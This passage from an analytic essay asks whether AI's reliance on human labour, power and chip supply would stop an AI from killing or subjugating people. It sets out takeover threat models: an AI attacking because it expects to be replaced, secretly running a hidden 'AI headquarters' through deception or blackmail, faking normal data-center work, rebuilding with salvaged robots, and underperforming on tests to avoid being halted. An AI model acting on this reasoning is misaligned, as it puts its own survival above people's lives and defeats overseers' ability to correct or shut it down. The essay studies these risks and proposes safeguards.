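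Cotra has two replies. One is that AI systems would already have the knowledge, because chipmakers would have trained them to do the Taiwanese workers' jobs. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, rewards a system for successful attempts, so it can learn skills that nobody has written down. This would require AI to spend time in the factories before the people disappeared, and chipmakers would have to share some of their most closely guarded secrets with it.

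She also replies that AI may learn well enough to work out the details again. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. However good it was at experiments, it would still have to wait for results. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced chip factory, so 20 complete trials in a row would take five years. Engineers can shorten this by testing single steps and running many wafers at once.

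At 9% attrition, 64% of accelerators would still be working after five years, so AI might survive a relearning period that long if robots kept the power on and the machines in repair. The slow decline of existing chips therefore supports Cotra's second reply more than her first, which requires the knowledge to be in place beforehand.

### Who would pay to automate it all

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that chip factories had an obvious reason to automate. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing the staff would save thousands of salaries but he doubted that the machines would run much faster. In a modern chip factory, overhead vehicles already carry the wafers and software schedules them. Much of the remaining human work is maintenance and tracking down defects, which are harder to automate.

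Cotra thinks the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and if a shortage of trained people limits expansion, a robot that can do their work is worth far more than a worker's salary. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but thinks the knowledge might be the hard part, rather than the physical work.

Companies have less reason to automate further up the supply chain. Few would spend a fortune automating a small supplier of one unusual valve. Cotra's answer is that general-purpose robots could learn thousands of jobs that weren't worth automating one at a time, much as a single language model learned to write essays, answer history questions and program.

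AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra imagines very intelligent systems directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades to develop. He compares the human body to a bird. Airplanes beat birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can also land on a branch. Little evidence exists either way, and disagreement about this route accounts for some of the gap between their forecasts.

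### Robots that build robots

Once robots can do nearly all physical work, they can make more robots, and the supply of human workers no longer limits growth. Binder estimated how fast this growth could be from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the machines and buildings each industry uses. Binder used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could expand together.

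The result was a doubling of physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. In the simplest terms:

doubling time in years = 0.69 ÷ share of its own equipment the economy can add each year

If machines could expand their own stock by 69% a year, compounded continuously, after replacing worn-out ones, the economy would double in one year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because new factories can't run without workers.

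Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought. They expect AI to direct human workers at first and robots to replace those workers later. They think robots and their factories could then double about once a year using today's physical technology.

Both estimates assume AI can already do all human mental work, and both describe growth after robots have taken over. Growth during the transition would be slower. In Binder's model of the transition, economic output takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The tables also can't show whether robots will learn the tacit knowledge behind each purchase. For example, they record that a chip factory bought a machine, but not the months an engineer spent making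 it work.

### Forecasts for thinking and for making things

The earliest dates in recent forecasts are for mental work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. At roughly that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

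Forecasts that include factories and mines give dates that are years later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early 2026, gives Cotra's median forecasts for parity and its own for a similar milestone that also includes winning wars.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
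| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Cotra, in Redwood Research | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
| Cotra, in Redwood Research | Parity in making and running AI | Median mid-2032 |
| Redwood Research | Parity in making AI and in war | Median late 2034 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 |
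| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by 2046, median about 2076, 10–20% never |

If AI could do all white-collar work by 2028, it could design robots and plan factories, but it would still have to wait for machines to arrive. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became so useful that demand surged at the end of 2027, production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million would be plausible. They assume that human managers run the expansion, so very capable AI might speed it up.

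Lee expects going from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary human abilities to at least 100 million affordable, repairable ones to take 10 to 20 years. His median of 50 years therefore leaves 30 to 40 years for inventing that first robot and for everything else that could go wrong. That seems too long if AI can do the work of top engineers before 2030. The robots might still spend years learning to manage without the last few thousand people, especially at remote sites where faults must be fixed quickly.

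## Whether AI's need for people protects them

An AI that killed everyone today would lose its repair crews at once and most of its electricity within days. If it wanted to go on existing, it would have a good reason to spare at least the people who keep it running. This dependence is a much weaker reason to expect that it would spare everyone else or that people would stay in charge.

### Two arguments from dependence

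The first argument is about what an AI would choose to do. AI Impacts offers it in reply to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead at the same moment. It has four steps:

1. An AI with a motive to kill everyone has goals that reach far into the future.
2. It can pursue them only while it keeps running, which takes power and new parts.
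3. At present, only people can supply these.
4. So it would not kill everyone before it could replace them.

The second argument is about what people could do:

1. AI needs work that only people can do.
2. People can refuse to do it.
3. Their refusal would cost the AI more than it could gain by harming them.
4. So people can restrain an AI by threatening to stop work.

Under Emerson's rule, one side's power equals the other side's dependence, so AI's need for people would give them power over it. Even if that is wrong, the need could still give AI a reason not to kill people. A dairy farmer has a good reason not to kill the herd, though the cows have no say in how the farm is run.

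*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) quotes the writer Samuel Butler, who supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on "the lower animals". The comparison is less reassuring than Butler seems to have intended, because people often treat the animals they depend on badly.

### An AI that doesn't care about the future

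AI Impacts accepts that its argument does not apply to an AI without long-term goals. It replies that such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone, because the usual motive is to collect resources and remove threats in pursuit of a long-term goal.

An economic model suggests that short-term goals could be dangerous in another way. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI so strong that nobody can punish it or escape from it. It can take everything people have, after which they produce much less, or it can tax them every year. It prefers to tax them if

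δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose an AI could either take everything people have, gaining 100 in the first year and 5 in each later year, or tax them 20 every year. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if it values next year's income at 84% or more of this year's, which is (100 − 20) ÷ (100 − 5). An AI that valued next year's income at 90% of this year's would therefore tax people, while one that valued it at 50% would take everything in the first year. Some researchers have proposed giving AI short-term goals as a safety measure, but Thompson warns that this could backfire.

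AI Impacts and Thompson could both be right, because a short-sighted AI has little reason either to plan human extinction or to look after its suppliers.

An AI could also destroy its own support by mistake. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a copy of the AI Impacts post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that plays at being a villain without thinking it through. It seizes computers, communications and power, wrecks the economy, and later needs maintenance that nobody is there to do. The commenter compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The first argument applies only to an AI competent enough to know what it needs.

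Dependence can still limit the damage from AI systems that don't plan. In Lo and Zhao's model, the systems that copy themselves most become the most common, whether or not they help people. Shared failures repeatedly disable many of them at once, and people restore them. If AI systems can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, the AI population collapses and people recover. Under these assumptions, AI can never drive the number of humans to zero. However, the harm in this model builds up over generations, and a pandemic that killed everyone in a month would leave no time for the AI population to shrink first.

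### An AI that expects to be replaced

Waiting is the safe choice only for an AI that expects to be around later. Suppose an AI gives itself a 20% chance of rebuilding industry after killing everyone. If it does nothing, it expects its developers to replace it, and gives itself a 10% chance of still running in two years. If it cares only about surviving to pursue its goals, it does better to attack, even though the attack will probably destroy it. This applies even if the developers suspect nothing and are just about to release a better model with different goals.

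*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats a similar choice as a game in which people decide whether to trust the AI or shut it down, and the AI decides whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would do at least as well by fighting as by cooperating, the game has no stable peace, because people who understand this will try to shut the AI down first.

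So the first argument depends on the AI's prospects under human control as well as its need for people. If the AI in the example had a 90% chance of being left running, it would wait. Promises to preserve the weights of retired models might also encourage an AI to wait, although one with urgent goals might not be satisfied with being stored.

### If every human vanished tomorrow

If every human vanished tomorrow and neither people nor AI systems had prepared for it, the AI systems' chance of surviving with today's machines would be far below 20%.

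| Time since people vanished | What probably still runs | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Most power plants and data centers, under automatic control | Anything that needs a person, such as a chiller that fails to restart |
| Days | Data centers on diesel, some dams and solar farms | Most of the grid; then data centers, 12 hours to four days after they lose grid power |
| Weeks | Sites with their own solar panels, and gas plants whose pipelines still have pressure | Most of the remaining gas plants, as compressors and wells lose power |
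| Months | A few isolated solar and hydroelectric sites | Sites that suffer a serious fault, perhaps one a month at a large data center |
| Years | Scattered small machines on solar power | Those machines too, as batteries and inverters wear out |
| Decades | Probably no AI at all | Nearly everything, though some solar panels would still make electricity |

The least certain entry is how long the grid would last. Without operators, a large grid might fail on the first day or last a week or two. Automatic controls handle ordinary changes in demand, but nobody would route power around a broken line or deliver coal. The Iberian grid collapsed within seconds even with operators on duty.

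The AI population would stop running when nobody refilled the diesel tanks, while most of its hardware still worked. Chip failures would take much longer to matter. Even if 9% of accelerators failed each year, more than 60% would still work after five years.

An AI that had prepared could manage better without people. Power plants would need much less fuel once homes and factories stopped using electricity, which is one reply to the first argument. The AI chips sold by 2025 need about 30 gigawatts, roughly 1% of the world's electricity use. But large power stations usually can't run at 1% of capacity, and most still need people to look after them.

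The idea works better with a data center's own generators. A 500-megawatt site might have 200 generators of 2.5 megawatts, each with two days of diesel. If the AI shut down nearly all its computers and ran the generators one at a time, the fuel would last 400 days. One generator could power more than a thousand accelerators and their cooling, enough for over a hundred copies of Kimi K3. The AI would have to control the building's switches, but no physical work would be needed unless something important broke. Within about a year, the AI would need robots that could bring it another source of power.

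### Byrnes's chip, solar panel and two robots

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a capable AI could rebuild from very little. In his thought experiment, everyone is dead, but an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is still running on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The AI can run another copy of itself whenever the robots salvage another chip and panel. The robots can also build more robots from scrap and repair one another.

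Byrnes points out that solar cells can work for 30 years and that GPUs can last for decades if kept cool and clean. The robots could find usable chips in ordinary houses and far more in abandoned data centers. They would eventually have to make new chips, but they could use simpler methods than people do, such as drawing circuits with electron beams instead of using EUV machines. Electron beams are too slow for any company to make chips that way in bulk, but robots with no competitors could accept the slow pace and build millions of electron-beam machines.

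A critic replied that the power grid would collapse within days and that the equipment would fail within weeks or months, because it depends on an industrial economy. This is a good objection if the AI runs in a large data center, but Byrnes had chosen solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. When he pointed this out, the critic agreed that such an AI could rebuild, slowly and painfully.

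Power is the easy part. One accelerator and its share of other equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts. If solar panels average a quarter of their maximum output, supplying that takes 5.6 kilowatts of panels, about as many as fit on a house's roof, plus batteries for the night.

The robots are the harder part. Another skeptic suspected that each generation built from scrap would be less precise than the last, and that building it would wear out the originals. Whether the robots multiply depends on a simple ratio:

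new robots per robot = working life ÷ robot-months of work to build one

If building a robot takes eight robot-months and each robot lasts a year, each one builds 1.5 replacements and the population grows. If each lasts six months, it builds only 0.75 and the population dies out. Nobody has built a robot from scrap using only other robots, so both figures are guesses. Starting with a thousand robots instead of two would protect the AI against bad luck, but the population would still die out if each robot built fewer than one replacement.

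Byrnes also assumes that an AI as capable as a brilliant human can run on about one chip. Kimi K3 needs eight chips and is far from able to run a repair shop through a robot's arms. If each AI needed thousands of chips, the robots would have to restore a data center before the AI could do much thinking.

The thought experiment also assumes that everyone is already dead, but killing everyone would be difficult. In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the weapons or factories involved, people who would help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to continue without human support. It would need the last because it would still have to kill the survivors after society collapsed. Vermeer's team thought a combination of engineered diseases could kill nearly everyone, but that isolated communities would be hard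 to reach. If 800,000 people survived, a few of them armed with hammers could easily defeat two robots.

Byrnes's case shows that the third step of the first argument, that only people can supply power and parts, could become false well before robots run the whole economy. An AI would need only enough robots to get started and enough scrap to last until it could make new chips. Acting that early would still be reckless for an AI that could safely wait. AI Impacts makes the same point about skills, since an AI that had never run its own supply chain would be risking its future on being able to learn how.

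### Who would have to stop work

The second argument needs people to stop something that AI can't do without. How well this would work depends on which people stop.

| Who stops work | How soon it affects AI systems | What other people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory workers | Growth ends within months; the number of working chips then falls by 3–9% a year | New phones, cars and medical equipment |
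| Data center technicians | Weeks to years, as faults build up | Other online services in the same buildings |
| Gas suppliers to one off-grid data center | Minutes to hours if it has no stored fuel | Very little |
| Grid workers, who disconnect only data centers | Minutes to four days, depending on backup | Online services and the businesses that need them |
| All grid and power plant workers | The same | Water, food deliveries and hospital care |

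A general strike would be a poor way to fight an AI, because it would harm people at least as quickly as it harmed the AI. A walkout at the chip factories would harm the public less, but it might take years to weaken an AI that already had enough chips. The best option is to disconnect only the data centers, which a few people could do if they controlled the right switches and valves. However, a group that small would also be the easiest to bribe or threaten.

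The public will lose more from a shutdown as companies give more work to AI, so even a carefully targeted one could become painful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that removing AI from the armed forces could eventually endanger a country's security.

Thompson suggests that even if an AI could take whatever it liked, people could bargain with it by delaying production, because it can't steal goods that don't exist. If people produced only enough to live on, the AI would have to pay them in advance for anything more. In Thompson's model, a patient enough AI does so. But the model assumes that all of humanity acts together as a single player, and that the AI would ignore people living at subsistence level. A real AI might threaten them instead.

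### Losing electricity for a week, a year and for good

A shared blackout is the crudest way to withhold something from AI, and it would affect the two sides very differently.

| Loss | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| All public grids for a week | Taps and shops run dry in many cities; many frail people die, but nearly everyone survives | Most large sites stop within four days; the stored models survive |
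| All public grids for a year | Famine is likely; tens of millions could die in the United States alone | Nearly all stay off; some models with a single copy on a worn drive are lost |
| All electricity for good | Billions die; perhaps 1.6 to 4.6 billion people could live this way in the long run | All stop forever |

People clearly do better than AI in a permanent power outage, since humanity survives and AI doesn't. A week-long outage almost reverses this. AI systems would stop completely and most people would carry on, but some people would have died, while the models would run as before once the power returned. Even after a year, AI systems might have lost little besides time, provided that enough people survived to restart them.

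This makes the second argument weaker than the difference in survival suggests. People would fear a threat to cut everyone's power for a week more than an AI that didn't mind a pause would. Cutting it permanently would be fatal to AI, but nobody would believe a threat to do so, because it would also kill billions of people.

However, a pause might matter a great deal to an AI in the middle of a conflict, because people could use a week without it to retrain it, delete it or change every password it had stolen. To do this, they would do better to cut power only to the data centers.

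### People who would help

Both arguments treat people as a single side, but in a conflict some people would probably work for the AI. Holden Karnofsky builds on this point in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that AI systems are no smarter than people and have no bodies at first, and he sets aside why they would attack.

AI systems would make up for their lack of bodies by running in large numbers. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. The computers that trained it could then supply 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of running time, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year. These copies could earn money, do research and find security flaws.

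The AI systems would still be vulnerable to shutdown, since people could attack the few places where most of the servers were. Karnofsky therefore expects them to look for a safe "AI headquarters". They could pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting servers and buying land for them, or promise allies better treatment after a takeover. They could also secretly use a company's data center while making it appear to do its normal work. From a headquarters like this, they could develop weapons and work with people to make robots that the AIs secretly controlled.

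The need for hardware makes a secret takeover harder. Running 300 million copies of an AI would take roughly 30 million H100 chips, each doing about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. That is about twice the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. A hidden 10-megawatt site could run only about 50,000 copies, though that is still as many minds as a large company employs, and they could work around the clock.

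Karnofsky's argument doesn't refute the claim that an AI would keep people alive, because the AI headquarters he describes would buy its power, chips and repairs from the human economy and would need that economy until its robots could take over. His argument is a much stronger objection to the second argument, that people could stop an AI by refusing to work. People can't strike against an AI they believe is working normally. If the AI has allies, they can keep its machines running while everyone else refuses.

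Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar result with bargaining theory. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group can get no more than it would if talks broke down, however badly the AI needs the input, because another group will always undercut it. The AI is in the same position as Emerson's home builder, who can choose among many lenders in town.

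AI Impacts objects that an AI would have to persuade or enslave everyone with the relevant skills, who are scattered across the world. That is a serious obstacle while AI needs tens of millions of people, but an AI wouldn't have to win over each person separately. Most employees do what their employer asks, so an AI that controlled the employers, or threatened the government, could leave the rest of the organization as it was.

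### Alive but not in control

People have often kept working for rulers they hadn't chosen. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, gives an example in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people. The group argues that Vermeer's team asked the wrong question when it calculated how hard it would be to kill everyone, because an AI that had taken control could decide later what to do with people and take as long as it liked.

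Germany had an army to occupy the Netherlands, and an AI would need soldiers or robots of its own. But the example shows that controlling a population is much easier than killing it. It also separates the two arguments, because the Germans needed Dutch workers alive but did not leave them free.

Thompson expects a powerful AI that needs human output to rule as a "rational autocrat", taking some of what people make but leaving enough for them to keep producing. It might even enslave people, but Thompson argues that it would still feed them, educate them and treat their illnesses as long as this increased what it could take from them. Thompson presents this as an optimistic finding, and it is a better outcome than extinction.

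An AI's need for people protects only the people it needs. If the AI population requires 50 million workers, the other 99.4% of humanity is not protected this way. For now, an AI could not easily remove those people without ruining the economy that feeds and supplies its workers. As robots took over more jobs, the AI could lose more people without harm to itself.

Mohseni's model indicates when people would start to lose out. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

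share of resources people need < (1 − θ) + γ

Here θ is the share of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and γ is the damage people could do to it if bargaining failed, as a share of the same output. Suppose AI makes the resources in human hands five times as productive, so that people need only a fifth of all resources to live as well as before. If θ were 70% and γ were zero, the AI would gain up to 30% of its full output from people's cooperation, so it could give them that fifth and still be better off. If θ were 90% instead, it would gain only up to 10%, and no deal would keep people at their old standard of living.

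People could therefore become worse off well before AI was self-sufficient. An AI that could keep 90% of its output without people would still have a reason not to kill everyone, since it would lose the other tenth. Mohseni gives the example of US horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles.

Mohseni's result applies to an AI that has no concern for people and wants the same resources they do. An AI that cared about people might treat them well long after it stopped needing them.

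### Time to prepare, and something to watch

The best reply from defenders of the first argument is that it doesn't have to hold forever. While AI needs people, they have time to make it safe. An AI that wanted to escape this need would have to do things that people could see, because it would have to practise surviving alone to be confident that it could. AI Impacts argues that it is much easier to notice a superintelligent AI making computer chips or maintaining its own power grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals.

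An AI could hide its practice at managing without people much more easily, though, if people were paying for that practice. Companies want robots that can run factories and repair power lines, and will probably buy as many as they can. An AI planning a takeover might only have to help them, and its preparations would be visible but look like ordinary economic growth. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without the few remaining workers.

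Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labor, power and chip production that AI needs still requires people, as well as how capable the models are. An AI that expected people to halt it for being too capable would have a reason to do badly on tests, even if it meant no harm. It would have more trouble faking the number of technicians at a power plant, because an inspector can count them.

The time is useful only if people act while they still have leverage. Mohseni suggests getting AI systems to commit to future terms now, and keeping some way to impose costs on them after they no longer need human work. The commitment would have to hold even if an AI later became able to outwit whoever enforced it. Without such a commitment, people who saw their leverage disappearing might halt AI development early, even if both people and AI systems would have gained from continuing. By some forecasts,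 people have less than ten years to decide what to do.
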